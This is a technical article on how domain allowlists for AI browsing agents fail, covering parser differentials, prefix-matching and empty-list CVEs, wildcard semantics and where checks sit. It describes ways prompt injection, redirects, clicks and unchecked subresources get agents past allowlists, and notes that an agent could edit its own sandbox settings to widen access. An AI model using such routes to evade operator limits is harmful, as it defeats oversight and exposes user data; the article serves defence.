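# How URL allowlists for browsing agents fail when components read an address differently, and how to build one that holds

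## How a domain allowlist limits a browsing agent, and how two readings of one address defeat it

A browsing agent is a language model that opens web pages and acts on them through a browser or a fetching tool. Software around the model passes it the current page, the model picks a next step such as clicking a link or filling in a form, and the software carries out that step and returns the new page, repeating the cycle. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) lists booking travel, shopping and data extraction among the tasks that such agents can take over. Because the model picks addresses as it goes, the operator cannot say beforehand which machines the agent will contact. A domain allowlist limits the agent to a list of hosts, or named machines, and the software refuses everything else.

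To apply the list, the software must work out which host an address names. Several programs interpret the address between the model and the network. If the program that approves it and the program that acts on it identify different hosts, the agent can contact a host its operator never listed, while the log shows an approved one.

### Why operators limit where an agent can go

The main reason is prompt injection, which is text in a page or document that an agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a form of social engineering in which a third party plants instructions in the conversation between the user and the model. Anthropic warns that "every webpage an agent visits is a potential vector for attack." One of the simplest attacks is to send the agent to an address the attacker has chosen.

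Training and filtering make prompt injection harder but don't eliminate it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved. Mudryi and colleagues cite a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, in which a separate detector cut the success rate of injections against a GPT-4 agent from about 25% to about 8%. That agent is several model generations old, so the exact rates mean little now, but even a low rate is enough for an attacker who can plant text on many pages. An allowlist, by contrast, sits outside the model, so in principle it holds even when the model has followed the attacker's instruction exactly.

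A domain allowlist protects, first, the data a browsing agent handles, which often includes passwords, session tokens and API keys. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, documentation for the coding agent Codex, gives an example in which the agent runs a script that posts its latest commit message to an attacker's server, and recommends limiting internet access to the minimum the task needs. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* similarly warns about letting the model process untrusted input alongside sensitive data. When operators attach sign-in headers to an agent's requests, Docker's *Fetch Tool* advises them to list the specific hosts that should receive the headers, calling such a list "the strongest guarantee against accidental exfiltration."

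The agent's position on the network is also at stake. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a trusted machine send a request to a place its owner did not intend. A company's internal services often accept connections only from inside the network, and an agent running there can reach them. MITRE's *CWE-918*, the entry for SSRF in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that attackers can use such a machine to bypass firewalls and scan internal networks. Cloud metadata endpoints, internal addresses from which a cloud machine can often obtain credentials, are another common target. The entry lists the weakness as "often prevalent" in AI products. Its examples include a toolkit for running language models, which attackers exploited in April 2026 for port scanning, and a framework in which a prompt injection leads to the forged request.

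MITRE recommends an allowlist when the legitimate destinations are known, as they are for an agent that files expenses or reads one vendor's documentation. An agent with an open-ended research task must be able to reach arbitrary addresses. For products like this, MITRE suggests a denylist but warns that attackers can often bypass one.

### The parts of a URL

A URL is the text that tells a program where a resource is and how to get it. Berners-Lee (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, the internet standard also known as RFC 3986, defines its parts. The following address contains all of them:

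`https://alice@docs.example.com:8443/guides/start?lang=en#install`

| Part | In the example | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Names the protocol, and with it the rules for reading the rest |
| Userinfo | `alice` | Optional sign-in part that stands before the host |
| Host | `docs.example.com` | Names the machine to contact |
| Port | `8443` | Selects a service on that machine; without it, the scheme's default applies |
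| Path | `/guides/start` | Identifies the resource on that host |
| Query | `lang=en` | Carries further data, usually as names and values |
| Fragment | `install` | Points to a place in the document; the browser does not send it to the server |

A plain domain allowlist checks only the host in a URL. text/plain's *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026), written by an engineer who works on Microsoft's security software, calls the host the most security-relevant part. Whoever writes a link can fill the userinfo, path, query and fragment with almost anything, including the name of a trusted site. Finding an approved name somewhere in the address therefore doesn't show that the link leads to an approved site. The check has to find where the host begins and ends.

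Punctuation marks those boundaries. The host begins after the double slash, or after the at-sign if there is a userinfo part, and runs until a colon, a slash, a question mark, a number sign or the end of the text. Berners-Lee warned in 2005 that someone can craft userinfo to look like a trusted domain name. The warning was about people reading a screen, but a program that puts the boundary in the wrong place makes the same mistake. According to the standard, simple parsers often leave userinfo, host and port as one string, so a programmer who uses such a parser must do the last and most delicate split by hand.

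Some URLs have no host. A `data:` URL contains the whole resource in its text, and a `mailto:` URL contains an email address, which follows different rules. So a check has to identify the scheme first.

### From the model's output to the connection

Suppose a user asks for a product's installation guide, and the model requests `https://docs.example.com/guides/start`. Programs interpret that URL at least six times before the first packet is sent.

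1. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, trace the route of such calls. The provider's server turns the model's output into a call object. Some providers then deliver the arguments as JSON inside a string, which the next program has to parse again. Gateways, client libraries and the agent framework may each parse it once more with a different JSON library. Escape sequences become ordinary characters here, before any code has treated the text as a URL.

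2. The framework may change the address. Browser Use, an open-source agent, shows the model placeholders in place of passwords and substitutes the real values just before it runs an action, so the text that runs can differ from the text that the model wrote. And if the model supplied only a path, some component has to combine it with the address of the current page. In that case the host comes from the page.

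3. Next comes the policy layer, the component that decides whether an address is permitted. In the version of Browser Use that Mudryi and colleagues examined, it was a short Python function that extracted a host from the text, compared it with the operator's list and returned yes or no. It did not hand on the host that it had computed.

4. The browser parses the address for itself. WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that browser makers maintain, specifies the result as a record with separate fields for the scheme, username, password, host, port, path, query and fragment. This is normally the enforcement layer, the component whose reading of the address determines where the request goes. When an agent uses a plain fetching tool, the tool's HTTP library has that role.

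5. If the host is a name, the operating system or a resolver turns it into a numeric network address. Berners-Lee's standard prescribes no particular lookup method and leaves it to each operating system which names it will accept. It also notes that some platforms interpret numeric notations that its own grammar excludes.

6. The browser connects and sends the request, and the server interprets what it receives. Its answer may be a redirect, which is an instruction to go to another address. The new address goes straight to the browser's parser, and the original tool call has no part in it.

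The order can vary. Codex, for example, has an optional network proxy that operators can configure with lists of allowed and denied domains. OpenAI describes it as a way to restrict commands' network traffic to that policy. The proxy makes the decision close to the connection. In many agents, though, the policy layer and the browser each compute a host from the text of the address, as in the list above.

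### Two hosts from one text

A parser differential exists when two components accept the same input and take it to mean different things. For a domain allowlist the failure looks like this:

```
address text  ->  policy layer computes host A  ->  A is on the list: approve
same text     ->  browser computes host B       ->  request goes to B
```

Host A never receives anything. It served only to obtain the approval.

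Most disagreements between parsers don't defeat the allowlist. If the policy layer and the browser disagree only about the path or fragment, the request still goes to the approved host. If the browser rejects an address that the policy layer accepted, the page fails to load. If the policy layer extracts an unlisted host where the browser would have gone to a listed one, the agent is blocked from a legitimate page. To get past the allowlist, an attacker needs to find just one address that both components accept, but from which the policy layer extracts a listed host and the browser extracts an unlisted one.

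Differences of this kind are common. WebKit (2016), the project behind Safari's browser engine, ran one malformed address through four browsers. Safari treated part of it as a host, Firefox treated the same part as a path, Chrome's result depended on the operating system, and Edge rejected the address. No shipping browser at the time passed more than about two thirds of the conformance tests. In 2022 the security companies Snyk and Claroty compared 15 URL libraries as well as browsers and command-line fetchers. Snyk's *URL confusion vulnerabilities in the wild* (2022) lists eight vulnerabilities caused by the differences, and attributes most of the findings to systems that used several parsers or to parsers that followed different generations of the standard. These measurements are too old to show much about current versions, but Anthropic currently warns operators who configure domain filters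 for its fetching tool that URL parsers may normalize Unicode characters differently.

A natural response is canonicalization, which converts the different spellings of one address into a single standard form. Host names are not case-sensitive, so the canonical form puts them in lower case. It also omits a port that matches the scheme's default, because the port is redundant. Without some canonicalization, an allowlist would refuse addresses it should allow because of a capital letter.

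But canonicalization also requires interpreting the address, and two components can do it differently. Percent-encoding writes a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, which lets a URL carry characters that would otherwise act as punctuation. Berners-Lee's standard requires programs to split the address into parts before decoding it, because a decoded character could otherwise be mistaken for a boundary between parts. The standard also forbids decoding the same string twice, but that rule is easy to break when half a dozen programs handle the address and each may decode it as a precaution.

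Another problem with canonicalizing an address only for the allowlist check is that the browser may still use the original text. text/plain recommends that security software convert addresses to a common form for all its matching, even if a real server would not accept the result. That makes sense for recognizing known malicious sites under many spellings, but an allowlist that checks only the common form may approve a different address from the one the browser opens.

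### Correct parts in an unsafe combination

Two components can read an address differently even when each works as documented. In other cases one parser is faulty. A published example is the domain check in Browser Use, which misread the userinfo part of the address.

The standards treat irregular addresses differently. Under Berners-Lee's standard, software should flag an error when an address breaks the rules of its scheme. The WHATWG standard, written for browsers that must handle decades of malformed links, classes many departures as "validation errors", which do not in themselves stop the parser. A browser may therefore repair an irregular address and continue, while a policy layer built on a different specification may extract something else from the same text. Because each program follows its own specification, both would pass their test suites.

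Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz make the same point about tool calls in general. Their attack works even when neither component is flawed on its own. The flaw exists only when the components are combined, so testing a single parser doesn't find it.

MITRE has two names for this situation. *CWE-435* covers errors that arise when components that behave correctly on their own are integrated, and MITRE reserves it for products that follow their specifications. If a product departs from its specification, the case is more likely to be misuse of an interface or an *Interpretation Conflict*, which MITRE defines as one product handling inputs differently from another and acting wrongly based on its perception of the other's state. MITRE acknowledges that the line blurs when widespread practice differs from the written standard, as it does for URLs. The classification matters less for judging a design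 than the fact that even thorough verification of the policy layer's parser doesn't show that the browser will read an address the same way.

### Who can influence the address, and what they want

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's conversation and local state, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each with its own private data), and the wider network. An attacker's address typically enters the conversation from a website or the wider network. The agent then sends a request to that address, which may include data from any of the other zones.

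The weakest attacker controls some content that the agent reads. For tool calls, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz distinguish this content attacker from one who controls a tool's description and schema, and from one who sits between provider and agent and can rewrite the call itself. The distinction is useful because the content attacker's text must first pass through the model, which may copy it exactly, shorten it, decode it or refuse to use it. Developers need to measure how often a peculiar address gets through intact, and it would be unwise to design an allowlist on the assumption that none will.

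An address can also reach the browser without the model writing it. When an agent clicks a link, the model may only indicate which element to click, and the browser takes the address from the page. A redirect can send the browser to a new address without a click. In both cases, the website supplies the exact characters of the address.

A reasonable threat model therefore assumes that the attacker has full control over the address text and full knowledge of both parsers, since many parsers are open source. The attacker may want to reach an internal service or send the agent's data to an outside server. Getting the agent onto an unlisted page can also be enough, since that page can hold longer instructions than the first one had room for. The operator still controls the list, the policy code and the browser. A listed site that turns hostile is a real danger, but it is outside this model because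 the check and the browser identify the same destination for the request.

### The property to guarantee

Against that attacker, a sound design must guarantee that the host approved is the host contacted, for every request. Let *p*(*t*) be the host that the policy layer computes from an address text *t*, let *e*(*t*) be the host that the enforcement layer contacts when it receives *t*, and let *L* be the set of hosts that the allowlist permits. A request may leave only if

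*p*(*t*) ∈ *L* and *e*(*t*) = *p*(*t*).

If either component cannot compute a host, no request leaves.

A weaker condition, *e*(*t*) ∈ *L*, would be enough to keep the agent on the list. The equality also ensures that passwords and log entries match the host the browser contacts. Suppose that `shop.example.com` and `docs.example.com` are both on the list and that the operator has attached a password for the shop alone. If the policy layer computes the shop but the browser contacts the documentation site, the software sends the shop's password to the wrong site, even though the agent never left the list. The log also records the shop, so anyone who investigates later will start from the wrong host.

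The guarantee must cover every request, which is the part designs most easily miss. A single page can cause dozens of requests for images, scripts and embedded frames, and any of them may be redirected. Each request or redirect has its own URL, so a check that runs only when the model calls a navigation tool covers the first request and perhaps none of the others. The guarantee must also hold after name lookup, because the connection goes to a numeric address, and the policy layer's approval of a name does not by itself determine which one.

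The equality must hold for every text that an attacker can supply, including texts that no standard permits. No finite list of test addresses can establish that for two independently written parsers. It is much easier to establish when the enforcement layer acts on the host that the policy layer computed and never derives a second one from the text. The WHATWG standard advises a party receiving a URL never to trust the party that sent it. A browser or proxy can still follow that advice by parsing the address again, comparing its own result with the allowlist, and refusing on any mismatch, but it cannot safely parse the address again and rely on the earlier approval.

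## Deciding what an allowlist entry permits

The guarantee above assumes a set *L* of permitted hosts, but an operator writes a short entry such as `example.com`, and someone has to decide what it permits. It might also cover `docs.example.com`, the same host on an unusual port, or unencrypted HTTP. Two components that extract the same host from an address can still disagree about whether an entry permits it, and a single component may permit more than the operator meant. Each entry therefore needs one exact meaning before anyone chooses a parser.

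### Which mistake to risk

Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, the document that engineers cite as RFC 6943, describes two ways in which a comparison can go wrong. A false match treats two different hosts as the same, and a false mismatch treats two spellings of one host as different. The consequences depend on what a match leads to:

| Error | Allowlist (a match grants access) | Denylist (a match refuses access) |
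|---|---|---|
| False match | The agent reaches an unlisted host | The agent cannot reach a legitimate host |
| False mismatch | The agent cannot reach a legitimate host | The agent reaches a forbidden host |

Security engineers almost always consider unauthorized access far worse than a refused request. An allowlist should therefore refuse whenever it is doubtful that a host matches an entry, even at the risk of false mismatches. The URL standard's comparison methods likewise strictly avoid false matches and tolerate some false mismatches. For that reason, Thaler warns that URLs can be a problem in denylists.

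False mismatches still cause problems, because an agent that is repeatedly refused can't finish its work, and its operator may respond by adding a broad wildcard or turning the allowlist off. A good rule lists the few variations that count as the same host and excludes the rest.

A product that has both an allow list and a deny list must interpret ambiguous entries narrowly in the first and broadly in the second. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this for numeric IPv6 addresses. Because these addresses contain colons, an entry without brackets may be an address alone or an address with a port. According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks every possible interpretation if the entry is in a deny list. In an allow list, it reads the entry as an address with a port or drops it, so that it never allows more than the operator wrote. But a deny entry that it cannot parse blocks nothing, so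 a typo can leave the forbidden host reachable.

### Comparing labels instead of text

A host name consists of labels separated by dots, and control over names runs from right to left. Whoever owns `shop.example` can create any name that ends in those two labels. A program that compares only the first or last characters of the text ignores the boundaries between labels. Suppose an operator lists `shop.example` and means that host and its subdomains:

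| Host in the address | Text begins with the entry | Text ends with the entry | Last labels equal the entry's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shop.example` | allow | allow | allow |
| `docs.shop.example` | refuse, wrongly | allow | allow |
| `workshop.example` | refuse | allow, wrongly | refuse |
| `shop.example.test` | allow, wrongly | refuse | refuse |

An attacker can easily get either wrong approval. The owner of `example.test` can put any labels in front of it, including a trusted name, and `workshop.example` is a different domain that someone else may register.

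To compare labels, a program splits both names at the dots. An exact match requires the host and the entry to have the same labels in the same order. A match that includes subdomains requires only that the host's labels end with all of the entry's labels, in order. This second match is equivalent to testing whether the host equals the entry or ends with a dot followed by the entry. Without that dot, an entry for `shop.example` would also approve `workshop.example`. Google Cloud's *UrlList syntax reference* specifies that the company's web proxy compares partial domains only by complete labels.

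Claude Code used the prefix comparison. Its web-fetching tool could contact certain trusted domains, such as the Python documentation site, without asking the user. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that versions before 1.0.111 only checked whether the text began with a trusted domain. An attacker could register a domain that began with the trusted name, and the agent would send requests there without the user's consent, which could leak data. The database published the entry on February 3, 2026, with a severity of 7.1 out of 10. Version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw, and OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) adds that users with automatic updates had already received the fix.

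This flaw would have remained even if the check and the fetching tool had shared a perfect parser. The prefix comparison would still have approved the attacker's host, and the tool would then have contacted that same host.

The mistake turned up again within months. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026), an advisory dated May 19, describes it in a server from the web-scraping company Apify that gives agents tools for extracting data from websites. One tool was supposed to fetch only Apify's documentation, but it compared prefixes and so could return arbitrary web content to the model, giving attackers a way to inject prompts. OSV's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026) lists versions before 0.9.21 as affected.

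### Exact hosts, subdomains and wildcards

Vendors disagree about whether a bare domain includes its subdomains. It does not for Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, but it does for the web tools described in Anthropic's *Server tools*. GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers AI agents that run in automated workflows, labels a sample entry "Exact domain (also matches subdomains)". Blaxel's *Proxy domains*, from a company that provides sandboxes, or isolated environments for running code, treats a bare domain as one host. So does Browser Use's *Safety*. Wildcards differ as well:

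| Product | `example.com` permits | `*.example.com` permits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | that host | subdomains only |
| Blaxel sandboxes | that host | subdomains only |
| Browser Use | that host, over HTTPS only | that host and subdomains |
| Docker fetch tool | that host and subdomains | subdomains only |
| GitHub workflows | that host and subdomains | that host and subdomains |
| Anthropic API web tools | that host and subdomains | nothing: the API rejects the entry |

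An operator who copies a list from Codex to Docker's tool therefore widens it without changing a character.

Matching exact hosts is a better default than including all subdomains because its errors are visible. When a host is missing from the list, the operator can find the refused request in the log and add the host. An unnecessary host on the list may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Including subdomains makes this more likely, since different teams, contractors or customers may run them and the operator has probably not looked at them all. It is more convenient, however, because a website may keep its images, downloads and sign-in pages on separate hosts, and an exact list breaks when the site adds another.

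Wildcards are most dangerous over a domain that many customers share. Cloud providers often give each customer's storage or virtual machine its own name under a common parent. An operator who wants the agent to reach one company's files may list a wildcard over that parent. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that any customer can register a name there, including an attacker. The security firm recommends approving the exact host instead. In products where a bare domain includes subdomains, listing the shared parent has the same effect as a wildcard, but is harder for a reviewer to notice because the entry has no asterisk. Even with exact matching, an approved site may itself let an attacker receive data.

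An asterisk at the end of a name is worse, because `example.*` would cover that name under every top-level domain, and those domains may have different owners. Docker and GitHub accept an asterisk only at the start. In Claude Code, a pattern ending in an asterisk applies to page fetches but has no effect on shell commands in the sandbox.

### Scheme, port and path

An entry that contains only a host name does not specify a scheme. Browser Use assumes HTTPS for a bare domain. GitHub permits both HTTP and HTTPS unless the entry begins with one of them, and supports that prefix for only one of its AI engines. HTTPS is the safer default because anyone who controls part of the network path can impersonate the listed host over plain HTTP. Thaler recommends treating unrecognized schemes as invalid, since the rules for comparing the rest of the address, including its default port, can depend on the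 scheme.

An allowlist entry without a port should permit only the default port. In Claude Code's sandbox, such an entry permits every port on the host, and Blaxel ignores the port in a request. This rarely matters for a public website, but an internal machine may serve documentation on port 443 and a database or an administration page on another port.

A domain allowlist works best without paths. Anthropic's API accepts them for web search, but an entry with a path never matches a web fetch, so an operator who reuses a search list for fetching would find those sites blocked. GitHub's firewall can filter by path, but it must first decrypt the agent's traffic if the request uses HTTPS.

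### Different spellings of one host

The rule has to ignore case, but Thaler warns that case-insensitive comparison can vary with a computer's language settings. Under Turkish settings, for example, some functions turn a capital I into a dotless ı, so a listed name that contains an I may stop matching. Converting only the letters A to Z, with I always becoming i, avoids this.

A name may also end in a dot, as in `example.com.`, which marks it as complete. If the dot is missing, some systems may try adding a local suffix to the name. Most software treats the two forms as the same. Docker removes the dot before matching so that nobody can evade a denylist by adding one. An allowlist can refuse names that end in a dot, which rarely blocks ordinary links because few contain one.

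Domain names with letters outside the English alphabet can be written as Unicode text, percent-encoded, or in Punycode, an ASCII form that uses labels beginning with `xn--`. The simplest rule is to store and compare only the ASCII form. Thaler advises checking whether a name is valid during or after conversion between these forms. Otherwise, an attacker could use the conversion to introduce a dot, which would change where the labels begin and end.

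The ASCII form also helps the person who writes the list. Latin and Cyrillic letters can look identical on a screen, so an operator might copy a lookalike name from a web page and approve the wrong site, a mistake that correct matching wouldn't catch. If the list accepts only ASCII, the lookalike has to appear in its `xn--` form, which is easier to spot.

The same numeric address can be written in many ways, so comparing addresses reliably requires converting them to binary first. Claude Code requires brackets around an IPv6 address in its list of allowed domains, but in its list of hosts that may receive a password or token, an address with brackets never matches. For an agent that only visits websites, leaving numeric addresses off the list is easier.

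Looking up both names and comparing their network addresses is an unreliable way to check for a match. Java's URL class worked this way when Thaler wrote in 2013. Unrelated sites can share an address, which produces false matches, and one site can return different addresses depending on the requester's location or the load on its servers.

### What an empty list means

An operator who leaves the allowlist empty may want to block everything, but a programmer may treat the list as an optional filter, so that an empty one blocks nothing. Some languages make it easy to confuse an empty list with a missing one. In Python, for example, both count as false in a condition.

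This confusion disabled the network limit in Claude Code's sandbox, which confines the shell commands the agent runs. The underlying library, sandbox-runtime, started its filtering proxy and restricted the network only if the list contained at least one domain. With an empty list, code in the sandbox could connect to hosts outside it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) confirms that the library did not properly enforce the sandbox when the policy allowed no domains.

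Version 0.0.16 of the library and version 2.0.55 of Claude Code fixed the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the update to November 26, 2025. Aonan Guan, a security researcher who later reported a separate flaw in the sandbox's proxy, told the outlet that affected teams had no way to know their sandbox had been off since October 20. The public record named only the library, which most Claude Code users had never heard of. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), which Spain's cybersecurity institute published on December 4, rates the severity at 1.8 out of 10, even though the flaw removed the whole limit for the operators who had chosen the strictest setting.

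Like the prefix comparison, this was an error about what an allowlist entry means. A single parser would not have fixed it either, because the software never compared an address with the list.

Products still differ in what an empty or missing allowlist permits. Codex permits no external destinations if the operator has not set a list. In Blaxel's sandboxes, an empty allowlist permits everything the denylist does not forbid. GitHub distinguishes an empty network setting, which blocks all access, from a missing one, which permits a default set of infrastructure hosts. Claude Code's sandbox now starts with an empty list and normally asks for approval when a command needs a new host. But in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, it allows unlisted hosts unless the operator or an administrator has locked the list.

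An empty allowlist should permit nothing, because a list can become empty by accident. A configuration file may fail to load, or a script may fill in a blank value. If an empty list permits every address, either fault removes the restriction without causing a visible error.

### A rule specification

The following specification suits an agent that visits known websites over HTTPS. Where the products above differ, it takes the narrower meaning.

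1. **Entry format.** An entry is a complete host name in lowercase ASCII with at least two labels. It may begin with `*.` and may end with a colon and a port number. The software rejects anything else when it loads the list, including schemes, paths, numeric addresses, trailing dots and asterisks in other positions. It reports the error and permits no requests until someone corrects the entry.
2. **Exact entries.** `example.com` permits that host and no other.
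3. **Wildcard entries.** `*.example.com` permits names with one or more labels in front of `example.com`, but not `example.com` itself. An operator who wants both lists both. Before adding a wildcard, the operator confirms that one trusted organization controls every name under that domain.
4. **Scheme and port.** Only HTTPS matches. An entry without a port permits port 443 alone.
5. **Comparison.** The software takes the host from the parsed address in its ASCII form, converts A–Z to lowercase and compares whole labels. It refuses hosts with empty labels or a trailing dot. It does not look up network addresses to decide whether two names are equal.
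6. **Result.** A request passes this check if at least one entry matches its host, scheme and port. The software refuses all others. There are no deny entries, so every doubtful case has the same safe answer.
7. **Empty and missing lists.** An empty, missing or unreadable list permits nothing. Unrestricted access requires a separate setting with an unmistakable name.
8. **One matching function.** Page fetches, redirects, shell commands and the code that attaches passwords all use the same function to interpret an entry.
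9. **Review.** Each entry records who added it, why, and when someone must review it. Names can pass to new owners, as Thaler notes, and an old entry would then permit a site that nobody approved.

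## Choosing where the address is checked: agent framework, browser or network proxy

The matching function in that specification takes a host and returns yes or no. Where the software calls the function determines which component parses the address to get the host, and which requests never reach the function.

The check usually happens in one of three places. The agent framework, the software around the model, can check an address before passing it to the browser. The browser can check each request before sending it. An egress proxy, an intermediary that all outgoing connections must pass through, can check each connection.

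| | Agent framework | Browser | Egress proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Full URL, as text | Full URL in separate fields, and the page or frame that caused the request | Host and port for HTTPS; full URL for plain HTTP, or if the proxy decrypts; often only an IP address and port for other protocols |
| Parser | Its own, usually a library of the programming language | The one that also directs the request | For HTTPS, no URL parser: the browser sends the host by itself |
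| Requests covered | Those that go through the checked tool | Those of that browser, if the check sits deep enough in its network code | Those of every program that has no other way out |
| Who could tamper | Any code that runs with the agent's permissions | A page that exploits a browser flaw, another extension, or an agent that can change settings | Whoever controls the proxy's machine or configuration |

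With HTTPS, a proxy has little of the URL to misread. The browser parses the address, asks the proxy for a tunnel to a named host and port, and encrypts what it sends through the tunnel. The proxy therefore checks the browser's own result against the allowlist. If the framework misreads the userinfo part of an address and approves the wrong host, the proxy still receives the name of the host the browser is about to contact, and refuses the connection. The proxy also has to interpret that name and find its network address, which can go wrong, but this is a much smaller job than parsing a URL. With plain HTTP, the proxy receives the whole URL and parses it again, which is one more reason to permit only HTTPS.

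### Every request a browser can make

Complete mediation is the principle that a system checks every access to every protected object. It is usually accompanied by two other conditions, that outsiders cannot alter the checking mechanism and that the mechanism is small enough to analyze in full. For a domain allowlist, the accesses are outgoing requests, and a browser makes many of these without showing them in its address bar.

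An address that the model writes into a navigation tool is easier to check than a click, because the framework already has the text. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, tried blocking Browser Use from navigating directly to a particular site, but the agent reached it by searching DuckDuckGo and clicking the result, without any attacker's help. A framework can look up a link's destination before it clicks, but a script on the page may change the destination during the click, and a button may have no address until a script computes one. If the framework instead reads the tab's address afterwards and goes back when the host is unlisted, the request has already been sent, along with any data in its path or query.

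A strict allowlist also blocks images, scripts, fonts and frames from unlisted hosts, so it will break many pages that the operator meant to allow. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of web pages and 66 of them on the median site among the top thousand. The sample Amazon policy in CELLMATE, a system that intercepts a browser's requests, adds four entries for supporting content, including a wildcard over an advertising domain. If the operator instead exempts images and other passive content, a page that can make the browser load an image from an unlisted host can send data to that host in the request's path or query. An operator who adds a host for supporting content is trusting it to receive whatever the page can send, even if the agent never opens a page there.

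Scripts can also send requests long after the page has loaded, while the agent is doing something else. A service worker, which is a script that a site installs in the browser, can run without an open page and handle requests on a page's behalf, so a framework that watches one page at a time may miss its traffic. WebSockets keep a two-way connection open. A host allowlist needs to check only the request that opens the connection, since later messages go to the same host. Meng and colleagues leave the messages themselves to future work because each application encodes them differently. This is a serious gap for their system because its rules distinguish viewing a shopping cart from placing an order. WebRTC, which browsers use for calls and direct data transfer, usually travels over UDP, which ordinary web proxies do not carry, so the network has to block it separately.

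A download begins with an ordinary request, but the tab may keep showing the old address, in which case a check based on the tab's address will miss the download. An agent also often has tools that do not use the browser, such as a page fetcher, a shell or a connector to another service, and no check inside the browser covers those.

Checking every request adds a modest delay. Meng and colleagues built a Chrome extension that intercepts requests and timed automated page visits on GitLab, a site for managing code. The average rose from 13.93 seconds to between 14.94 and 16.02, depending on the number of rules. They also replaced the model with scripts that carried out 12 attacks directly, as a fully hijacked agent might, including sending secret tokens to an attacker's domain. The extension blocked all 12. Every attack needed an action that the policy forbade, so the result is evidence that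 the extension catches forbidden actions, but it doesn't show how well people can write the policy.

### Checking in the agent framework

Playwright MCP, Microsoft's tool for letting a model drive a browser, accepts one list of origins (combinations of scheme, host and port) to allow and another to block. Playwright's *Configuration* calls these lists "convenience defenses to catch unintended access, not a security boundary" and warns that they do not affect redirects and that someone can deliberately bypass them. For real isolation, it directs operators to the permissions of the surrounding application. An earlier page, Playwright's *Networking and Security*, had presented the lists as a way to ensure that an agent only reaches trusted content. Anyone who relied on the earlier wording when setting up an agent should recheck that setup.

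The tool also has options to block service workers and to send the browser's traffic through a proxy. But the proxy option is a browser setting, and it comes with a list of domains that skip the proxy. It controls egress only when the network blocks every other route out of the browser.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, checks more addresses within the framework. It checks direct navigations before they start. It also intercepts forbidden page loads, in the main window and in frames, during clicks, typing and other interactions and for a limited time afterwards. This closes the gap that let Browser Use reach a blocked site by clicking. The interception covers only that period, so an operator needs another control for requests that a page starts by itself later. OpenClaw offers the same host rules for its separate fetching tool, including for redirects.

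The other weakness of checking addresses in the framework is tampering. The framework often runs on the user's own machine, and anything that can send it commands or edit its configuration can get around its list. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) describes one such flaw in Playwright MCP before version 0.0.40. The server did not verify where requests came from, so a malicious web page open in the user's browser could invoke its tools. An agent that can write files may also be able to change its own settings. Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands from doing this by default, but Anthropic warns that if an operator turns off the file restrictions and keeps the network ones, a command can edit the settings and widen its own access on the next run.

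The allowlist's guarantee can't depend on a check in the framework, but the check is still worth having. It can return a plain message that a host is off limits, so the model can try something else, whereas a refusal from the browser or proxy may look like a broken website.

### Checking inside the browser

A check in the browser's network code solves the parser problem because it compares the same host the browser will use. The browser can also trace each request to the tab and frame that caused it, which matters when a person and an agent share a browser. A proxy receives the person's and the agent's traffic from the same program, so it can't easily restrict one without the other. Meng and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of filtering at the network. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, argues from the vendor's side that the browser already holds the employee's identity,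 open tabs and access rights, so an organization can apply the same rules to the agent as to the employee.

Google's design for Chrome, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), is the most detailed public example. Each task has a set of origins the model may read and a set where it may also click and type. A gating function that never receives web content decides which origins are relevant. Before the model can navigate to a new origin, a second model, isolated from page text, must approve. The second model also vets navigations to new origins that a page starts. Chrome accepts an address written by the model only if it is a known, public URL, because a model could put private data into an address it made up.

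This design differs from a domain allowlist in two ways. First, a model decides what is relevant, so it can make mistakes that a comparison of labels cannot, although the browser then enforces the decision mechanically. Second, part of the design limits what the model reads, not what the browser requests. Chrome withholds unrelated frames, such as advertisements, from the model, but the user still sees them on the page, so the browser must have loaded them. Iqbal found that this kind of filtering can also miss text that a third party's script writes into the main page, because the browser attributes that text to the site itself. On 1,270 real pages, this standard attribution missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed.

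Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the origins on which the agent may act. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported that Google launched the feature, called auto browse, in January 2026. In August 2026 Berschadski described the same restriction to relevant origins and added that Chrome's browsing history marks pages the agent opened in the background as agent actions. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists two policies that let administrators set fixed lists of URLs where auto browse may and may not act, but notes that the feature is not yet available to managed accounts.

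In March 2026, AWS announced that customers can apply Chrome's enterprise policies, including URL filtering, to the hosted browser their agents use (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA*). AWS applies managed policies to every session, and they cannot be overridden, so an agent can't lift them even if it can click through the settings pages. Before relying on such a URL filter, an operator should test whether it covers embedded resources or only pages.

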